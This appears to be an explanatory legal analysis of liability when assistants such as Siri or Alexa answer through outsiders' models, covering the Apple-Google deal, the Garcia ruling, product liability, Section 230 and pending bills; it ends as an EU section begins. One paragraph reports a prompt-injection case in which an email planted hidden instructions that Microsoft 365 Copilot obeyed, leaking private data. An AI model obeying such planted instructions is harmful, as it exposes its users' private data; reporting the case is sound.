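# Responsibility for Harmful Outputs When a Platform's Assistant Runs on Models Built by Outsiders

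## How an outsider's model comes to speak as a platform's assistant

Several companies are often behind a voice or chat assistant such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or OpenAI's ChatGPT, though it looks to its user like one company's product. The firm whose name is on the device may license the underlying language model from a competitor, pass some questions to another firm's chatbot, or let independent developers add software that answers through the same speaker. This matters mainly when the assistant does harm, for example by giving a dangerous medical instruction or sending a private message to a stranger. Somebody then has to work out which company could have prevented the harm and which should pay for it.

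Up to four parties are involved. The base-model developer trains a general language model, a large and expensive program that turns a prompt into text. The outside team builds the model or add-on that produces the answer, sometimes on top of another developer's base model. The platform is the company whose assistant, store or device the user believes they are using. The user typically knows only about the platform. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is an outsider when ChatGPT answers a question inside Siri, and it is the platform when an outside developer builds an add-on for ChatGPT.

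To users, the chain looks like a single assistant because every answer reaches them under the same name, voice and appearance. The platform controls this assistant identity, which is usually the only clue users have about who is speaking. For example, a sentence in Siri's voice sounds the same regardless of whose model composed it.

### Four arrangements

Platforms bring outsiders' software into their assistants in roughly four ways, and the outsider's role is much easier to see in some than in others.

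A platform can offer another company's model, or one derived from it, under its own name. For example, Siri AI, the rebuilt Siri in Apple's iOS 27, uses technology from Gemini, Google's family of language models, but users encounter it only as Siri.

Or the platform can visibly hand off the request, with its assistant passing it to another company's assistant and showing the reply under that company's name, as Siri does with ChatGPT. Mendes (2026) reports in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that users of the iOS 27 Siri app start with Siri and can change to ChatGPT at any time.

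Add-ons are a looser arrangement, in which the user opens a third party's software inside the assistant. Examples include Alexa skills, which are voice applications, and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outsiders configure with their own instructions, files or connected services. An add-on has its own name, but its answers come through the platform's speaker or chat window.

The last arrangement, in which a platform serves a competition entry to the public, is rarer. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon let Alexa customers talk to socialbots, conversational skills that university teams had built.

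Apple is worth examining closely because it already uses two of these arrangements, is preparing to extend a third, and has built but not opened a system that would make the arrangements harder to distinguish.

### Gemini under Siri's name

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026). They said that the next generation of Apple's own models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple said that, after an evaluation, it chose Google's technology as the most capable foundation available.

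On 8 June, at its developer conference, Apple published a technical overview of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Engineers specialised all five from a common starting model. Two run on the user's device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger has 20 billion, of which it activates 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on servers: a general-purpose model, an image model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the hardest reasoning and the tasks that require operating other software.

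Apple's executives stressed the limits of Google's role. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters after the keynote, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He said that Apple uses neither the models Google deploys to its own customers nor Google's app code, and that Siri's knowledge does not come from Google Search. Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice-president for AI, said that Apple had trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Training one model to imitate the answers of a stronger one is called distillation.

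MacRumors concluded that Google's contribution was distillation and not a wholesale adoption of Gemini, which goes a little beyond what the remark supports. A model can start as a copy of Gemini and also learn from Gemini's outputs, and "based on Google's Gemini models" in the January statement fits that history better. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* recounts the opposite reading by Jason Cross of Macworld, who concluded that four of the five models are customised versions of Gemini and that Cloud Pro is essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data. That is also an inference, and it fits poorly with Federighi's denial that Apple uses the models Google gives its customers. NVIDIA, which supplies chips for the project, describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google", which doesn't resolve the disagreement.

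How the assistant's model was developed bears on fault. If Siri AI repeatedly gives bad advice about a particular drug, the error could have come from a starting model supplied by Google, from imitation of Gemini's answers, or from Apple's later training. These would be three different mistakes by different people, and the public record does not show which of them were possible.

Apple did the visible safety work itself. Its overview lists a taxonomy of sensitive content, safety training in many languages, separate "guardrail" models for particular languages, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) with refinement by native speakers. The overview reports that human graders preferred the new general server model on 64.7 percent of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7 percent. It gives no comparable figure for safety, only a claim of "significant progress", so outside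 observers cannot tell how often the guardrails fail.

Cloud Pro is also the only model that runs on another company's premises, using NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains, from Google's side, the serving platform that Apple and Google built together for it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a design meant to prevent Google from gaining control over what the model does by hosting it. Apple keeps "complete control" of the server software, and Apple devices trust only servers whose software Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware involved. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

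The same design restricts who can read the conversations. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original account of the system, requires that personal data never be available to anyone but the user, "not even to Apple staff", and that servers not keep it after replying, even in debugging logs. This strong privacy promise also means that someone investigating a harmful answer should find no server-side transcript. And since software that Apple calls the System Orchestrator chooses the model for each request, the user will not know which of the five produced the answer.

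Some of this rested on Apple's word when it was announced. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reported in June that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use, although Apple had promised them access to the server software. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms of the cloud arrangement (InfoQ, 2026), but Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that Google licensed Apple a specialised Gemini model of about 1.2 trillion parameters for about $1 billion a year.

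### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple's older deal with OpenAI, from June 2024, has gone badly. OpenAI had expected it to bring in billions of dollars in subscriptions, according to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*. OpenAI complained that Apple had made the feature hard to find, because users had to ask for ChatGPT by name and the replies appeared in cramped windows. By June 2026, OpenAI's lawyers were considering a breach-of-contract notice.

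From the standpoint of responsibility, the friction OpenAI disliked was useful, because a user who has to say "ChatGPT" before ChatGPT answers has a fair idea of who is answering. A smoother hand-off would probably have brought in more subscribers, but it would also have made the change of speaker easier to miss. An outside team's commercial interest can conflict with the user's interest in knowing who is speaking, even when the team wants its name on display.

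Apple and OpenAI have since gone to court, though over other matters. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that former Apple employees had taken hardware secrets to the company. *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) called the suit "a major rupture" in the partnership. Elon Musk had separately sued both companies, alleging that their agreement gave ChatGPT an unfair advantage over rival AI services. *Musk withdraws lawsuit against Apple over OpenAI deal* (Kitson, 2026) reported that he dropped the claim against Apple in September but continued the one against OpenAI. In a filing in that case, OpenAI said ChatGPT's integration with Apple's software had been "dramatically underperforming", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. OpenAI had reason to play down the deal's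 value, since it was defending itself against the claim that the deal gave it an unfair advantage.

These disputes, though none is about a harmful answer, show that the two companies may be suing each other when they need to investigate an incident together. Anyone setting up such an arrangement should plan for that possibility.

### Extensions, which Apple built and did not announce

The June test version of iOS 27 also contained a framework called Extensions, which Apple left out of its keynote. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, described a settings panel and an App Store section that would let users choose between ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude inside Siri. Both were in the software, but Apple had switched them off from its servers. Apple had discussed access with all three companies.

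The Next Web suggested three reasons why Apple might have built this without announcing it. The first was that Apple was keeping Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union, arguing that EU competition law would oblige it to give rival assistants the same deep access to personal data, and inviting those rivals in during the same week would have looked odd. The second was the threat of legal action from OpenAI, which stood to lose its exclusive place. The third was that Apple wanted its own assistant to get the attention. These are plausible guesses, and Apple has confirmed none of them.

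In September, a reverse engineer who goes by pdfu demonstrated the hidden feature. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes two separate systems, the first of which would add models such as Claude to the list where ChatGPT already appears. In the demonstration, the user asked Siri to have Claude create a reminder. Claude interpreted the request, and Siri then carried it out because the reminders app holds private data. In another task, Claude made a spreadsheet file by itself.

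The second system would go further and replace Apple's server model altogether with an outside model. That model would prepare the answer and pass it back to Siri, which would present it in its own voice or window. For tasks, the outside model would work out what to do and Siri would do it. If pdfu's account is right, this would replace a visible hand-off with something much closer to the Gemini arrangement. One large difference is that Apple trained, tested and put guardrails on the models it derived with Google's help, whereas here Siri would present answers from a model that another company trained and could presumably keep changing.

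Users could not turn on either system when TechSpot reported on them in mid-September. In early November, Apple opened a separate preview in which developers can test their apps' actions inside Siri AI, with App Store submissions to follow in spring 2027, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. This brings the add-on arrangement to the new Siri, letting it operate other companies' apps without letting those companies' models speak as Siri. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) adds that the preview has daily limits, EU restrictions and future charges for heavier use.

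John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, told analysts on 2 November that Siri's abilities would expand gradually, as Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. Prior also cites a Bloomberg report that Apple aims to add agent-like functions, which let the assistant carry out whole tasks by itself, as early as 2027. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), published on 3 November, reports Ternus saying that Apple wants such tools in Siri AI, but only once it can be sure that users understand the risks. Although this condition concerns agents rather than the choice of model, it would be hard to exempt an outside model that plans tasks for Siri to execute.

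### Who controls what

The table compares the four arrangements, with an Alexa skill standing for add-ons.

| | House name (Siri AI) | Visible hand-off (ChatGPT in Siri) | Add-on (Alexa skill) | Competition entry (Alexa Prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose name does the user hear? | Siri | ChatGPT | The skill's own name, usually in Alexa's voice | "Alexa Prize socialbot", in Alexa's voice |
| Who can change the model after release? | Apple | OpenAI | The developer, on its own servers | The university team, under Amazon's rules |
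| Who sees the conversations? | By Apple's design, only the user | OpenAI receives what Siri passes on | Amazon, and the developer for requests to the skill | Amazon and the team |
| Who can switch it off? | Apple | Apple within Siri; OpenAI altogether | Amazon or the developer | Amazon or the team |
| Who receives money? | Google, reportedly about $1 billion a year from Apple | OpenAI, if users subscribe | The developer, from sales in the skill, less Amazon's share | The team, in grants and prizes from Amazon |

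The add-on column would have different entries for custom GPTs. Their makers can rewrite the instructions, but OpenAI runs the underlying model, and the makers do not see users' chats.

The row on changes after release probably deserves the most attention. After Amazon reviews an Alexa skill, the developer can change its answers without touching anything Amazon reviewed. The power to switch something off also gives a platform less control than it appears to. Apple can remove ChatGPT from Siri but cannot repair it, so its only remedy for a dangerous answer may be to withdraw the whole feature from everyone.

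### Three senses of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for an assistant's answer may mean any of three things. Suppose Siri AI tells a user to double a dose of medicine, and the user ends up in hospital.

People who ask who is responsible for a harmful output may be asking who owes compensation. Courts decide this by applying the law to the injury. A contract can then move the cost to another company, so the company that pays may not be the one that made the mistake. Contracts typically do this through an indemnity, which is one party's promise to pay another's losses.

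People who ask who is responsible may be asking who had a duty to prevent the harm. It makes most sense to place that duty on whoever could test the model, filter its answers or limit what it can reach, and several parties can have it at once. Scientific American describes a case where the platform mostly held this power. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could plant hidden instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, which later obeyed them and leaked private data. Better training of the base model might have helped, but the company that decides whether an assistant may read mail and send data out can block such leaks entirely. Ternus's wish that users first understand the risks covers only part of this duty, because users who understand the risks still can't see a hidden instruction.

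Or they may be asking who has to explain publicly what went wrong. That is usually the company that presents the assistant as its own. The patient's family and reporters will call Apple, whether or not the error began at Google, and Apple will have to say something before anyone has established the cause.

With Siri AI, all three kinds of responsibility fall mainly on Apple, which put its name on the product, wrote the guardrails and controls the software. With an Alexa skill from a hobbyist, they are much more divided. Amazon would face the questions, but the hobbyist was the one who could have corrected the answer, and may have no money to pay the person the answer injured.

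## Who answers to an injured user in North American law

A lawyer for an injured user will usually try to hold the platform liable, because it is often the only company that could pay a large judgment. No North American court appears to have decided whether a platform must pay when an outside team's chatbot, running through the platform's assistant, hurts someone. Lawyers argue from related cases, some about chatbots and others about dog leashes and laptop batteries. In the United States, most of these claims arise under state law, so the same facts can lead to different outcomes in Texas and California.

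### The Garcia case

The closest American decision concerns Google, which allegedly supplied technology for another company's chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounted Garcia's allegations. Her son became dependent on characters modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones* and was messaging one of them moments before his death. Character Technologies' founders had developed LaMDA, a chatbot model, as Google engineers. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left that November to build their own company.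 Google began supplying the company with specialised cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders.

Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The ruling therefore does not establish that the app caused the death or that Google built any part of the app. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

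### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured user must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the injury. The user can bring this claim against any company in the supply chain, because liability depends on how each company behaved.

The defendants in Garcia argued that they owed no duty because they had no special relationship with the boy that would oblige them to prevent self-harm. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for likening control over an app to a hospital's custody of a patient. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Conway found that, on the facts alleged, releasing the app to the public was enough to create this duty.

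The condition about control suits a claim against a platform. A company that can test a chatbot, filter its answers and disconnect it will struggle to argue that the risk was beyond its control. A company that only lists an app in its store can make that argument more easily.

A platform that reviews outsiders' software can take on a further duty of care. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American Law Institute summary of case law, a company that undertakes safety work for someone else can be liable if its carelessness injures a third party, for instance because people relied on the work. An injured user could make this argument against a platform that advertises its add-ons as safety-checked. Checking nothing avoids the argument but makes the platform look careless under the ordinary negligence test.

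Defendants will argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and owed nobody a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Foreseeability should be easier to show when a chatbot gives medical advice to the patient who then gets hurt.

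Causation may be harder to prove in a medical case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Such a claimant has to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner, and that going sooner would have helped. He also needs a record of the conversation, and under a privacy design like Apple's, which keeps no transcript on the server, his own screenshot may be the only one.

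### Product liability

Product liability can spare the user from proving carelessness. The manufacturer of a defective product is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, and in many states so must each business that sold the product on its way to the user. Strict liability is less strict for faults of design, where many states require the user to show that a safer and practicable design existed. (Most of Canada's common-law provinces have no strict product liability, so a claimant there generally has to prove negligence or breach of contract.)

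Product liability law is hard to apply to chatbots, because courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopaedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, and that the publisher, which had not written the book, had no duty to check them. A platform whose assistant passed on bad medical advice from an outsider's model would probably cite *Winter* first.

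Garcia complained about what the characters said, including remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product after a man alleged that it had distracted the driver who hit him.

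This line is less stable than it looks, because Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" could apply to almost any bad answer. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose does so because somebody chose its training data and left out a filter. The claimant will blame the missing filter, while the defendant will describe the problem as a wrong sentence. The Garcia case ended before an appeals court could decide between these descriptions.

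The defendants also invoked the First Amendment, arguing that users have a right to receive speech. Conway let them raise their users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold, so early in the case, that a language model's output is speech. If a higher court holds that it is, claims based on a chatbot's output will become much harder to win, while claims about missing age checks would be less affected.

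### Suing the supplier of the model

A component supplier can be liable for the finished product in two situations. Either the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective.

Conway allowed Garcia to proceed against Google as a component supplier. She said Google would have supplied nothing if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app would not have existed without Google's processors. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats jointly with Saturn, and the court found that the company had not taken a substantial part in the integration.

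The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the maker's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that the company knew. Its cloud services counted as substantial help because Google had tailored them to one customer. By contrast, the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to hold Twitter responsible for terrorists' use of a service that it offered to everybody.

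Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage Character.AI's app "or any component part of ...". Google was in any case an unusual supplier. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Character.AI as "developed in Google, spun out from Google", and then partly brought back. A developer that sells the same access to every customer through a public interface would be much harder to hold liable on Conway's reasoning. Google looks more exposed with Siri AI, because it and Apple publicly describe their work on it as joint.

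Nobody had to prove these allegations, because the parties agreed to settle. They told the court so on 7 January 2026, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Google and the founders were part of the agreement and that the defendants also settled four other cases. Other judges may still adopt or ignore the reasoning in Conway's ruling.

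Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why claimants look beyond the maker. The company, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, entered Chapter 11 in October 2026 and put itself up for sale (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants waiting alongside its other creditors.

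The main later developments concern companies' own models. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed. The suit concerns false statements by Google's own AI, so Google has no outside developer to blame. In a pending case, a school was the intermediary between Google and the user. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple brought a product liability claim against Google, alleging that Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide on a Chromebook issued by her school.

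### Selling another company's product as one's own

A platform that puts its own name on an outsider's model may be liable as if it had built the model itself. Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) applies this rule to a business that "sells or distributes as its own a product manufactured by another", which lawyers call an apparent manufacturer. The rule helps claimants most in states that protect ordinary retailers from claims about defects they did not cause, because it treats the company as the maker rather than as a retailer.

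Courts look at what a reasonable buyer would have understood. In *Rublee v. Carrier Corp.* (2018), for example, a shipyard worker's family sued Pfizer over asbestos products that carried Pfizer's name and logo but were made by a subsidiary. The Washington Supreme Court held that a jury should decide whether a reasonable person would have taken Pfizer for the manufacturer.

Under the older version of the rule, in the *Restatement (Second)*, words such as "made for" do not by themselves remove the seller's liability, particularly if the label fails to identify the real maker clearly. "Powered by" on a settings page looks like the modern equivalent.

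ChatGPT inside Siri probably falls outside the rule, since Apple shows the reply under ChatGPT's name. Siri AI also falls outside it, because Apple trained and specialised the models itself and is their actual manufacturer. The rule would matter most for the unreleased system that TechSpot described, in which another company's model would prepare answers that appear under Siri's name. Even then, the user would first have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product.

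### The Amazon marketplace cases

Even when an add-on carries the outsider's name, a user can argue that the platform sold it. American courts have disagreed about this argument in suits over goods that independent merchants sell through Amazon.

Heather Oberdorf lost the sight in one eye when a retractable dog leash broke and recoiled into her face. She had bought it through Amazon from a merchant that shipped it directly, and neither she nor Amazon could later find the merchant. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a panel of a federal appeals court held that Amazon counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law. The panel stressed that Amazon might be the only company the buyer could reach, and that it could remove dangerous goods and spread the cost of injuries far better than she could. The full appeals court then set the ruling aside and asked Pennsylvania's highest court for guidance, but the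 parties settled before that court answered.

*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) has proved more durable. Angela Bolger was severely burned when a replacement laptop battery exploded. Amazon had taken her payment, stored the battery and sent it in Amazon packaging. The Hong Kong merchant never appeared in court. A California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable because it had placed itself between merchant and buyer at every step. In 2021 another California panel reached a similar result in *Loomis v. Amazon*, which involved a hoverboard that the merchant had shipped directly.

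The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had stored and shipped for a merchant. The court held that a seller, under the state's product liability statute, must at some point have held legal title to the goods and given it up. Amazon did not count as a seller because it had never owned the remote.

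The Texas court decided *McMillan* on ownership of the remote. In *Oberdorf* and *Bolger*, the courts gave weight to Amazon's control over the sale and to the buyer's difficulty in finding anybody else to sue. Physical handling did not decide these cases, since Amazon stored and shipped the remote in *McMillan* but never touched the leash in *Oberdorf*.

This difference is large for assistants because users get access to a hosted chatbot but never own it. A test based on title would therefore exempt almost every platform from liability, while a test based on control would cover many of them. Amazon takes the payment for an Alexa skill, carries every word between the skill and the user, and can remove the skill at will, which is at least as much control as it had over Bolger's battery. But a battery is undoubtedly a product, and the comparison does not establish that a skill is one.

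### Apparent agency and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Apparent agency applies to services as readily as to goods. A company that leads people to believe someone is acting on its behalf can be liable for that person's carelessness as though the belief were true. The user must show that the belief was reasonable and came from something the company said or did. Many states also require proof that the user relied on that belief.

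Franchises are a good comparison. In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp.* (1997), a woman bit into a heart-shaped sapphire in a Big Mac. An independent company owned the restaurant, but the signs, uniforms and menu were McDonald's. An Oregon appeals court held that a jury could find she had relied on McDonald's itself for the quality of the food. Many courts have reasoned similarly about hospitals whose emergency doctors turn out to be independent contractors.

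With an assistant, the apparent agent would be the outside team rather than the model, since American agency law does not recognise software as an agent. A shared voice and appearance could take the place of the uniforms and signs. The claim has two weaknesses. It makes the platform liable only for a wrong that the outside team committed, so the user must still prove that the team was careless. The claim also weakens as the disclosure gets clearer, so a user who had asked Siri for ChatGPT by name would probably lose.

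British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal reached a similar result more directly in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that a traveller could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

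The tribunal in *Moffatt* held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It did not ask who had built the chatbot. A platform that presents an outsider's model as its own assistant is therefore unlikely to succeed in Canada by blaming the outsider. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no court, and it involved a modest financial loss and a chatbot that carried only the airline's name. It offers much less guidance on cases where a platform visibly hands the user off to a separately branded chatbot.

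### Section 230

A platform in the United States may be able to defeat many of these claims at the outset. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The platform would argue that the outside team is that other provider, and that the platform carried the team's words as a forum carries its members' posts.

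Google recently used this defence successfully as an app store operator. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had advertised its Play Store as safe while allowing cryptocurrency scam apps into it, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. The defence is strongest for an app store, because the user picks an app and opens it separately.

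Injured users have a stronger argument against a platform's immunity when the harmful content comes from its assistant. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the platform and the outside developer can both be providers of the same answer. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a flat-sharing website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. It held that the site lost its protection for questions about sex and sexual orientation that it required users to answer, but kept it for comments that users wrote in an open box.

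By that standard, a platform that only reads an outsider's text aloud in the assistant's voice has the best case for immunity, because the voice may make bad advice more persuasive but doesn't cause the error. A platform that instructs the outside model to sound confident, or that rewrites its answers and drops the warnings, has contributed to the danger. A platform that supplies the model has contributed most, as OpenAI does for custom GPTs and Character Technologies did for characters that users had designed. Garcia alleged that those characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data, regardless of what users had typed in. The defendants in her case mainly argued about the First Amendment and the meaning of "product", so the ruling offers little guidance on Section 230.

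The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 230 covers generated text. In a nonbinding remark during the 2023 argument of *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected.

Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations, which matters because an assistant often chooses where to send a question. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York treated matching users with content as part of publishing, and so immune. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after the app showed her a video of a choking challenge, and a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. If *Anderson* is right, a platform whose assistant chooses a particular chatbot for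 a medical question could be liable for that choice, even if Section 230 protects it from liability for the chatbot's answer.

### Statutes and bills

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to the fault of other people. A platform can therefore still blame the outside team, but neither can blame the AI system itself, as Air Canada tried to do.

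Congress has passed nothing comparable. The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no later action. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

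The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle whether AI is a product by declaring it one, much as the European Union's new product liability rules do for software. It would place liability mainly on the developer, meaning whoever designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system. A deployer, who operates the system for its own use or for others, would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer was present in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable for everything the developer would have owed, and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

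This would release platforms almost automatically when the outsider is OpenAI and leave them fully exposed when the outsider is a hobbyist. That gives platforms a sensible incentive to check whether an outside team can pay before its model answers users. However, the bill does not take into account whose name the answer appeared under. Its definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, so a platform that retrained a licensed model with permission would fall outside it, although the platform would probably count as a developer in its own right.

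A stricter model bill for state legislatures, from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026), would treat frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability along the chain, which lets an injured person collect the whole sum from any one liable company. The AI LEAD Act also uses the phrase "jointly and severally", but only for the portion of the harm that each company caused, which removes most of the phrase's usual effect.

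The newest federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Three members of the House released an outline on 19 November 2026. In their statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promised civil penalties and said that states could adopt stronger protections, but did not mention compensation for injured people. The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That wording would suit a case where an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, but it fits less well where a chatbot misinforms its user, who may not be a third party.

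Two other drafts would have a similar effect. The CLAIM Act, drafted by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would place a duty of care on deployers as well as developers, according to Stone in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

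### A hand-off that goes wrong

Suppose a phone company called Larch has an assistant called Wren. Nadia, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks Wren whether she can use ibuprofen for back pain. Wren passes the question to a health chatbot that Dosewell, a small outside team, built on a large developer's base model. The chatbot wrongly replies that the combination is safe at normal doses. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and a week later Nadia is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

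Her claim against Dosewell is the easiest. The interaction is well known, and a team that offers a health chatbot should have tested for it. A claim against the base-model developer is harder. If Dosewell bought the same access as every other customer, nothing in the case resembles Google's alleged involvement with Character.AI.

Against Larch, a great deal depends on how the answer reached her. The table gives the likely position in two versions of the story.

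| Claim or defence | Wren announces Dosewell, and the reply carries its name | Wren gives the reply in its own voice and never mentions Dosewell |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Arguable: Larch chose where to send medical questions | Stronger: Larch also hid a reason for caution |
| Strict liability as a seller | Possible in California, very doubtful in Texas | The same |
| Apparent manufacturer | Fails | Good, if the chatbot is a product |
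| Apparent agency | Weak | Good, if Dosewell was careless |
| Larch's Section 230 defence | Serious | Still arguable, but weaker if Larch shaped the answer |

Nadia's lawyer would probably start with negligence and concentrate on Larch's decision to route drug questions to Dosewell and on whether Larch tested the chatbot on common interactions. Because these facts concern Larch's own conduct, they give Nadia the best chance of getting past both Section 230 and the rule that words are not products. Larch would answer that she ignored the warning on the ibuprofen packet, an argument that could reduce her damages in most states and defeat the claim in a few.

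If Dosewell then went bankrupt, current law would not automatically make Larch pay in its place. Under the AI LEAD Act, Larch could have to pay, even if Wren had told Nadia exactly who was answering.

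## Who answers to an injured user in European Union law

The Product Liability Directive and the AI Act are the two laws that matter most when an assistant injures someone in the European Union. The directive lets injured people claim compensation from companies. The AI Act sets duties for companies that build or use AI, and regulators enforce it with orders and fines. The fines go to public budgets, so injured users receive no money from them.

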